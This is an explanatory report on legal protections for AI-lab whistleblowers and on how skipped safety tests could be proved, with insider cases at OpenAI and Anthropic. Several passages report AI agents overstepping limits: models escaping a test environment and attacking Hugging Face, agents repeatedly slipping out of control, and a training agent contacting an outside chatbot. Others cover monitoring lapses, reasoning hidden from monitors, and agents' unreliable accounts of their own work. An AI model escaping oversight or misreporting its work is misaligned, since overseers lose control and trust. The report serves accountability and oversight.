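The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2026 this protection has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The directive defines breaches as acts and omissions that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of the rules. Someone who reports an evaluation that satisfied the wording of the AI Act but tested nothing useful could therefore argue that they are protected. The directive would not protect someone who reports a broken voluntary promise unconnected to any EU rule.

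Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, employees can report within the company or to a designated public authority. In late 2025 the EU launched an online tool for secure reports about AI. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, mainly when an official report has led to no appropriate action, when the public faces imminent danger, or when reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A confidential report to a private safety group does not fit well into any of these categories, because the group is not a public authority and the report is not a public disclosure.

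It is uncertain how much this helps an engineer in San Francisco, because California law normally governs their employment. It should be more useful to staff in the labs' European offices, if their companies comply. AIWI says it has good reason to believe that several AI companies' internal policies violate the directive, but it has not published the details.

### The federal bills

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create one for AI. It would protect reports about violations of the law, security vulnerabilities that could let outsiders steal model weights, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. A danger could qualify without breaking a law or threatening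 a minimum number of deaths. The text published by Grassley's office would forbid retaliation against independent contractors as well as employees.

The bill would still not protect every report of a skipped test. Suppose the previous version of a model came close to the danger threshold in the biology tests, and the lab released a stronger version without testing it. An engineer could reasonably call that a specific danger. If the previous version had performed no better than a search engine, the engineer would find it much harder to identify any danger, and the report might have no protection if skipping the test broke no law.

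Like the California laws, the bill would not protect reports to private safety groups or the press. But it would stop employers from using contracts to take away the rights it creates, or from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. Arbitration can be useful to employers. For example, Transformer reports that after Meta's former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical book, the company enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book.

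Congress had not passed the bill as of the latest available reports. The tracker page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (wtfvote.us, 2025) lists no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate remained stalled. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's text with one that only a Senate committee had passed. Even if the Senate adopts the amendment, the protections could still be removed in negotiations with the House.

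Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, though Grassley's original bill already mentions contractors. If passed in the meantime, another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would prohibit states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. California might then be unable to extend SB 53's duties to smaller companies.

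| Law or bill | Protects a report of a lapse that broke no law? | Private safety group a lawful recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | No | No, but a lawyer is |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | No | No |
| SB 53 | Only if it poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | No; public disclosure is sometimes protected |
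| Federal AI bill and defence amendment (not passed as of mid-October 2026) | Only if it involves a substantial and specific danger or a security vulnerability | No |

### Proving retaliation

Many employees in the United States, including most OpenAI staff, work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing someone for making a protected report, but the employee has to show that the report led to the dismissal.

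Under SB 53, a covered employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the only one. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. That standard has no official percentage, but 75% is a common rough equivalent.

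Suppose an engineer reports a skipped test and the lab then dismisses the engineer, giving the copying of files as its reason. The court thinks it 60% likely that the report contributed to the dismissal, which is enough for the engineer to succeed at the first stage. It also thinks it 65% likely that the lab would have dismissed the engineer for the copying anyway. That would be enough for the lab to win at the second stage under an ordinary more-likely-than-not standard, but SB 53 requires clear and convincing evidence, so the lab would lose. If the lab could show that it had dismissed the last five employees who copied similar files, the court might raise its estimate to 90%, and the lab would win.

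Strict and consistent security rules therefore help a lab defend itself in court as well as protect it against spies. If the lab enforces its rules only against critics, comparing the engineer's treatment with that of other employees could expose the retaliation, but the lab holds the disciplinary records needed for that comparison.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who used SB 53's anonymous channel has to show that the company knew or guessed who made the report, which the company can deny. An employee who reports under their own name has much better evidence that the company knew, but is easier to retaliate against. Keeping a dated copy of the report with a lawyer would help to prove that the employee wrote it, but not that a manager who cut their bonus knew this.

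A bonus cut, a dull assignment or a missed promotion is also harder to connect to a report than a dismissal is. One insider told AIWI they expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Several people may write a poor performance review and give many reasons for it, some of them true. The divided burden of proof helps the employee, who need only show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but they must still find evidence that it did.

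Under SB 53, a court can order temporary relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant it. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If the order returned the engineer to work during the case, the engineer's shares might also keep vesting, and they could be worth far more than the salary.

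Under the European directive, once employees show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. Under the federal AI bill, complaints would go first to the US Department of Labor. According to LegisTrack, an employee could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

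### What the companies have published

A company can give its staff more protection than the law requires, but employees considering a report need to know what it has promised. In 2025 AIWI found that OpenAI was the only one of six major AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. In late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs. What each company publishes may have changed since these reports.

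AIWI also asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and how many of the people who file them complain of retaliation. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer reported on it. AIWI's founder said one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the publication campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their legal rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in writing every year. This should improve on the low awareness that AIWI's early survey found, at least among safety staff. But the law does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing procedures, so outsiders, including people deciding which lab to join, still cannot compare them.

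Publishing a policy against retaliation makes it easier to cite, but if the policy gives employees no contractual right to that protection, a dismissed employee may be unable to sue over it. A lab could address this by writing the policy into its employment contracts. It could also waive confidentiality for reports to a named outside safety group, with limits on technical details. That would provide the independent recipient that the Right to Warn signatories asked for, without waiting for Congress to act.

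### A secure government channel

LawAI proposes that federal AI legislation include a formal process for receiving whistleblowers' reports, such as a hotline or a government office. Existing railway and road transport laws direct agencies to set up similar processes for security problems. Ideally, the office would already have experience with sensitive AI information. LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting reports from frontier developers.

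A secure government office for receiving reports would address much of the case for secrecy, because an engineer could describe a dangerous result to officials equipped to store it safely, without competitors or journalists seeing it. LawAI thinks the office would reassure companies most if it were the only legally protected channel for reporting. But then an employee whose report the office ignored would have no other protected option. Letting employees report to a second body, such as a congressional committee, if the office did not act within a fixed period would reduce that risk while keeping trade secrets within government.

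California already has part of such a system. Covered employees can report to the attorney general and use an existing state hotline, and their reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports each year. SB 53 requires a lab to update an internal whistleblower every month but does not require the attorney general to update people who report to the state.

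A secure channel keeps a report from leaking, but it does not ensure that officials will understand the report or act on it, which lab employees doubted in AIWI's early survey. The government may also have its own interests, especially when it is the lab's customer. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so an employee working on a model for a federal agency may be less sure that the law protects them.

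The channel would be most useful if employees did not have to bring any documents. An engineer could tell the office which model, test and dates to ask about, and the office could demand the records from the lab. The engineer would not have copied anything, which would remove one of the lab's easiest grounds for dismissal. The office would need the power to compel the lab to hand over records and enough staff to act quickly. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it sets no such period for the raw test logs.

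## Undocumented knowledge and the proof of a skipped safety step

Even complete test logs might not show whether a lab had tested a model properly. A log records which test ran, when, and what the model scored. The quality of the test depends on choices that experienced staff make by judgement and rarely write down.

### What written records leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied this kind of knowledge in organisations at least as secretive as an AI lab. They interviewed dozens of current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories and compared their recollections with the history of how the bomb spread. Designers told them that the computer programs for simulating an explosion were approximations, and that people needed years of work beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the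 output. The documents recorded designs and results but not that judgement. Britain's experience fits this account, because several of its scientists had helped to build the first bombs at Los Alamos, yet Britain took about five years, from 1947 to 1952, to test its own. Shortages of money and materials explain part of the delay, so its length does not show how much know-how was missing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if one generation of nuclear weapons designers retired without training another, the world would to some extent have uninvented the weapons, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. The same is true of much laboratory work. As The Independent explained the idea, even experienced scientists cannot carry out some procedures until someone shows them how, or until after long trial and error.

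Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities involves similar judgement. According to METR, labs commonly promise in their safety frameworks to run tests that do not underestimate what their models can do. To keep that promise, testers have to choose the right wording, tools and number of attempts, and notice when a model scores low because it refused a task rather than because it lacked the ability.

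Suppose a log shows that a model scored 41% on a biology test with a danger threshold of 50%. An outsider would conclude that the model passed. An experienced evaluator would notice that the model refused to answer 20% of the questions, so it was right on 41 of every 80 it attempted, or 51%. The team normally repeats such a test on a version of the model trained not to refuse, but nobody has ever written that practice down. If the team skips the repeat, no document shows that a step is missing. An employee who reports the omission has to explain to the regulator how these tests work and then prove that the team normally runs the repeat.

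The nuclear comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect. A lab can store the questions, settings and answers from an AI test, and another expert can run it again, which nobody could do with a nuclear explosion. Evaluators also move between labs and outside research groups, so a regulator could hire one. But AI testing is a much younger craft than weapons design was in 1995, and two honest evaluators may disagree about what a proper test requires.

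### How a departure becomes normal

The people who know a procedure best may also stop seeing departures from it as lapses. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the classic study of this. The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and its designers assumed that the gas would not damage them. When engineers found an eroded ring after a flight in 1981, they analysed the damage, calculated that there was still a margin of safety and accepted the erosion. The damage was worse on later flights, and each time engineers and managers expanded what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

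Vaughan expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. Some of their decisions looked like violations at first, particularly the waivers that let shuttles fly despite a known problem with the joint. But Vaughan concluded from the archives that NASA's procedures allowed these waivers and that people had mostly followed the rules. The staff might have honestly said no if someone had asked them in 1985 whether they had seen any wrongdoing.

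Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, was still worried. Six months before the accident, he warned in writing that a failure of the joint could kill a crew. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, they could not prove that cold had caused the earlier damage, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew the advice. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when a more cautious organisation would have asked for proof that it was safe.

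No comparable study of an AI lab exists, but some evidence from OpenAI suggests the same pattern. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule after he resigned. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he described a policy of "iterative deployment", under which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge. If weak safeguards at release are part of the plan, one more gap is hard to notice.

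As at Thiokol, some employees still noticed the problem. Months before OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time (The New York Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). After the attack, OpenAI's chief scientist said that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

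Normalisation could happen faster at an AI lab than at NASA. The shuttle flew 24 times in almost five years before the Challenger accident, whereas a lab may release several models in a few months, and each uneventful release is a precedent for the next. A rushed test also leaves no physical evidence like the damaged ring, which anyone who examined the joint could see once crews had recovered the boosters from the sea. However, Vaughan studied one organisation after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered. Many organisations probably relax a rule because it really was too strict, and no accident follows.

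### One complaint, four possible lapses

Suppose a lab promises in its framework to do "sufficient" testing for biological risk before release. The team's internal plan allows ten days for eight tests. An employee tells a regulator that the team used only three of the ten days. The employee could be describing any of four different lapses.

If the team never ran one of the tests, the plan lists eight tests and the logs contain seven. This gap is convincing only if the logs would have recorded the eighth test if it had been run. If outside biologists normally run that test on their own computers and send in a report, the missing entry proves little. The company could also answer that it ran the test on an almost identical earlier version of the model, or that another test measured the same thing.

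The team may instead have run all eight tests in a hurry. The logs would show start and finish times and the number of attempts at each question. Suppose the plan called for 100 attempts at a certain question, the team made 30, and the model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer falls from 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) to 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). A regulator can do much more with that figure than with a complaint about haste. The company may reply that days are a poor measure of testing, because with enough extra computers the team could have made all 100 attempts in three days. This may well be true for automated tests, and if so the logs would contain all 100 attempts. The reply is less plausible for sessions in which biologists question the model.

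Third, the team may have set a result aside. Suppose the model scored 58% on a test with a threshold of 50%, the team changed some settings, ran the test again and got 44%, and the release report gave only the lower score. This lapse leaves good evidence, since the logs contain a run that the report omits. The company will say that the first run was faulty, and it may be right, because tests of this kind do break. A regulator could repeat both runs if the company kept the model version and the settings, but would still need people who were there to say whether the team found the fault before or after it saw the score.

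Finally, a manager may have interpreted "sufficient" loosely. In that case the records are complete. The manager wrote that three days of testing were enough because the new model closely resembled the last one, and everyone signed. The regulator can only compare this with the usual standard. Three days looks odd if the last five releases each had between nine and twelve days of testing. But if testing fell from ten days to eight, six, five and then four, three days looks normal because the standard has drifted, as it did at NASA. The regulator would do better to compare the release with the oldest of the five, or with practice at other labs.

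To find out which lapse took place, if any, the regulator would need four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could establish | How the company could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The team intended to spend ten days on eight tests | The plan was a draft, and stricter than the framework required |
| The logs | Which tests ran, on which version, for how long and with how many attempts | Some records are incomplete, or extra computers made up for the lost days |
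| The decision record | Who approved the release, which results they saw and what reasons they gave | The approvers knew about the shorter schedule and judged the evidence sufficient |
| The usual standard | How much testing earlier models and other labs' models received | This model was a minor update, or testing has become more efficient |

A reason for the decision that someone wrote down before the release is much better evidence of honest judgement than one the company drafted after the regulator's first letter.

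A regulator with legal powers may still struggle to get these records. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September 2026 as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint gives only the state's side and has not yet been tested in court. But if its account of OpenAI's responses is accurate, the subpoenas did not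 quickly produce the internal plans and logs that an investigator would most want to see.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant to the case, because unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. But the caption suggests that a regulator may find it easier to prove that a company misled the public or caused a hazard than that it broke a particular promise in its framework.

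### Promises too vague to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives some idea of how vague those promises are. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made stronger promises by matching one another's commitments.

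All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The researchers also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

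A company can lose points because its framework omits something, and the criteria come from industries with decades more experience, so these scores do not measure how many promises are too vague to break. For an insider, though, a missing promise and a vague one have much the same effect, since neither gives them anything definite to accuse the company of breaking. The study also notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53.

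OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. If leadership rejected one, an employee who reported this would be describing a decision that the framework permits. That decision would be a lapse only if the remaining safeguards were insufficient, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, "in some cases", models the company uses only internally.

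Some of this flexibility is reasonable. A company that promised exactly ten days of a particular test might have to keep running it after a better one appeared. A framework could avoid this by letting the company replace a test if it publishes the change and the reason before the release. An insider could then easily check whether the company had done so.

### Three disputes about OpenAI's testing

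An early public dispute about rushed testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the tests, which took about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the schedule had been tight but that they had finished the work. Since the two sides largely agreed on what had happened, the dispute was about whether the testing was enough, and the framework set no minimum number of days that could have settled it.

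OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the extra safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

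OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

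Outsiders could argue about this clause because both the framework and the system card were public, but they could not find out what OpenAI's staff had thought it meant before the model was ready. The company's explanation would look like an excuse if the safety team had been preparing the extra safeguards for months and dropped them in the final week, but it would be much more credible if the team had always read the clause the narrower way. Old messages and the memories of the people involved could show which of these happened, so an insider could contribute a great deal even to a dispute about a published text.

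*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a further complaint that the Midas Project made in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of human control. The safety reports for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It published evaluations under that framework, but the Midas Project says they do not assess loss of control.

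This allegation is more precise than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a tier is either in the report or absent. But an outsider can see only that OpenAI did not publish one. The staff may have assigned the tiers and left them out of the report, assigned them under different names, or never assigned them. These are very different lapses for anyone asking whether the company did the work, and some might not be lapses.

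### What an insider must believe and what a regulator must prove

Under SB 53, insiders need only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act, though many may assume that they need proof before they can safely report. American courts applying similar wording in other whistleblower laws usually ask whether the employee really held the belief, and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have held it.

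In the invented case, suppose the employee is an evaluator who knows the plan, saw the team stop after three days, and found no results for one of the eight tests. The evaluator reports that the test was skipped, but a regulator later discovers that an outside laboratory had completed it and sent the results straight to management. The evaluator should still have protection, because there were good grounds for the report even though the company violated nothing. Now suppose an engineer in another department reports a skipped test because the release felt hurried, and the guess happens to be correct. The company has violated its framework, but the engineer may not have strong enough grounds for protection.

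For a penalty, the state has to show that a violation took place, normally to the more-likely-than-not standard of a civil case. Suppose a court thinks it 80% likely that the team never ran the eighth test and, if so, 60% likely that the testing was insufficient without it. The chance of a violation on this ground is then 48%, and the state narrowly loses, although each part of its case looked stronger than the other side's. With a framework that named the eighth test as compulsory, the second question would disappear and the state would win at 80%. (Courts don't multiply probabilities like this in practice, but every extra matter of judgement does give the defence another opening.)

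Vague wording can also weaken the employee's protection, since it is hard to have a reasonable belief that a company broke a promise with no clear meaning. Tacit knowledge may help, because an experienced evaluator who can explain why three days could not have been enough has better grounds for that belief than a layperson, even if no document sets out the standard. A note made at the time would help to show what the evaluator knew and thought. It needs only the test's name, the model version and the dates, and the employee should follow the company's rules on confidential material when writing and storing it.

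### Safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI and others are trying to write more of this down. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already prepare them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could use them to explain how they followed their frameworks, including the more subjective parts.

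In the invented case, a safety case would require the lab to claim in writing that it had tested sufficiently for biological risk and to list its evidence. A missing test would leave a visible gap. A manager who thought three days were enough would have to explain why before the release, and reviewers could object. Safety cases should therefore be particularly useful against stretched clauses, which otherwise leave little to investigate.

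Safety cases are less useful when a team has set a result aside, because the people who write them also choose which results to include. A reader would see the score of 44% and have no reason to suspect that the first run had scored 58%. However, the document would give an insider who knew about the first run a specific written statement to contradict, and a contradiction is easier to explain to a regulator than a general complaint that the team handled its results badly.

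In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still a goal. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. Before each move, the model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

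Such reviews can change decisions. The chair of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized the company's restructuring. But the November document leaves some discretion. According to the Japanese account, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, but the company does not promise that it will. The company does promise to investigate any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and lets any employee nominate an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the advisory group decides. It is unclear whether a test that nobody ran would count as an incident under this policy.

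### Logs from automated work

AI agents now do much of the technical work at the labs, and they can leave a fuller record than people do. An agent that runs a biology test can store every command, answer and score with the exact time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all use of its frontier models in research, including training and testing. If the company keeps those records, a test should leave a trace in the central system even if the team responsible writes nothing down. An investigator could then see fairly quickly that a test never ran or that it stopped after 30 attempts.

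A lapse in monitoring is unusually hard to prove, because it removes much of the evidence of what happened while the monitoring was off. Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate this. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to examine it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. An investigator could check that timeline almost minute by minute. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, by contrast, monitoring was not running on the model responsible. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

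The volume of complete logs is also a problem. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, and it acknowledges that training involves large numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one. The record of a skipped test may go unread for months, which makes an insider who knows where to look more valuable to a regulator. Relying on an agent's own summary of its work would also be unwise, because the computing system's automatic records are better evidence than the model's statement that it completed all eight tests.

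Logs help much less with questions of judgement. They can show that the team ran a test twice and reported the lower score, but not what the team leader said on the call between the two runs. They also cannot show whether an experienced evaluator would have thought three days was enough.

Automation may also reduce the number of people who know how a test went. If agents do the work of a six-person test team, perhaps only two people will know, one who set up the test and one who read the results. If the employer thinks a known critic is ten times as likely to report as anyone else, as assumed earlier, the critic's share of the suspicion would rise from 67% in a group of six to 91% in a group of two. Opening the logs to 200 employees would cut that share to about 5%, but only if access records did not show who had read the logs.

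Having fewer human testers could eventually also weaken employees' ability to recognize a poor test. People learn to spot a misleading score by running tests and getting some wrong, much as weapons designers learned when to distrust their simulations. If agents run nearly all the tests, a lab may have excellent records but few employees who can tell when a test was poor. It could guard against this by having staff repeat a sample of the automated tests by hand, and by rotating the job so that more than two people learn what a proper test looks like.

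## Cases of insiders who spoke out at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic involved people who objected to a product, warned about where AI is heading, or talked to outside researchers about safety. None began with a public report that a team had skipped a test, but these cases are still the closest evidence there is of how the two companies treat staff who raise concerns. In most of them, the company and the former employee disagree about why the employee left.

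### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI #8* notes that most of the details come from Aschenbrenner himself. In a podcast interview that June, he said that he had earlier given board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI brought it up when dismissing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

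Much of the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal is about whether one document was confidential. OpenAI could support its case by publishing the document, but if it was confidential, publishing it would do the damage that the rule exists to prevent. Secrecy rules can therefore give a company both grounds to dismiss someone and a respectable reason to withhold the evidence. Small groups of suspects matter little in this case, since by his own account Aschenbrenner was asking for feedback and had nothing to hide.

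### An executive's dismissal, January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice-president who led a product policy team. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that she had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation false.

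The timing does not help decide between these accounts. Objecting to launches is part of a product policy executive's job, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. The useful evidence is in the complaint, the investigation notes and the company's handling of similar complaints. OpenAI has good reason to keep all of this private, because publishing it would expose the colleague who complained.

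Both explanations could be partly true. A manager who wanted a critic gone might fire her over a valid complaint against her that would have earned someone else a warning. The case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. It is weak evidence about whistleblowing, because the executive was arguing inside the company about a product it planned to sell, and nobody has said publicly that she reported a broken promise.

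### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, and had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing ahead without acting responsibly. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that two researchers still at Anthropic supported him under their own names. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

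Coxon's warning described what his colleagues believed, so he didn't need a secret document to make it, and they could confirm it without revealing anything about a model. He could easily have stayed anonymous, but the warning was persuasive because of his name and former job.

Solender also reports that Coxon gave up his equity. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later, so the equity may have been worth a lot. But an employee who resigns after four months normally forfeits most or all of their grant, whether or not they speak publicly. The loss is evidence of how strongly Coxon wanted to leave, but it doesn't show that Anthropic penalized him for speaking out.

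Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Dozens of members called for action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special session of Congress, a select committee on AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Coxon did not prompt that bill, since Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

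Little of this became law. The House had only four days in session before the November election, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. The main federal response that month was a voluntary accord between the White House and the companies. Some lawmakers were also unconvinced. One senior Democrat told Axios anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

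Anthropic and OpenAI acted faster than Congress. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he would match this. Coxon's resignation came during a run of disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside systems, which would have put pressure on the companies anyway. His warning drew far more attention than a report of a single skipped test is likely to draw, but we can learn little from it about what would happen to someone who reported a particular lapse.

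### Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff who favoured more outside scrutiny. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), they had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

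The dismissals reportedly grew out of a search for a leak. On 1 September, *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning steps less visible to people. Reading those steps is one way researchers can catch a model that is planning something forbidden. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal, which relays an account in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their Signal chats.

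The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood, a safety organisation, had examined the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. The company had reason to worry about spying because, weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

OpenAI told the *Journal* that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Each of the three gave a more specific account on X. The table combines those posts with their joint letter, as reported in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

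| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it |

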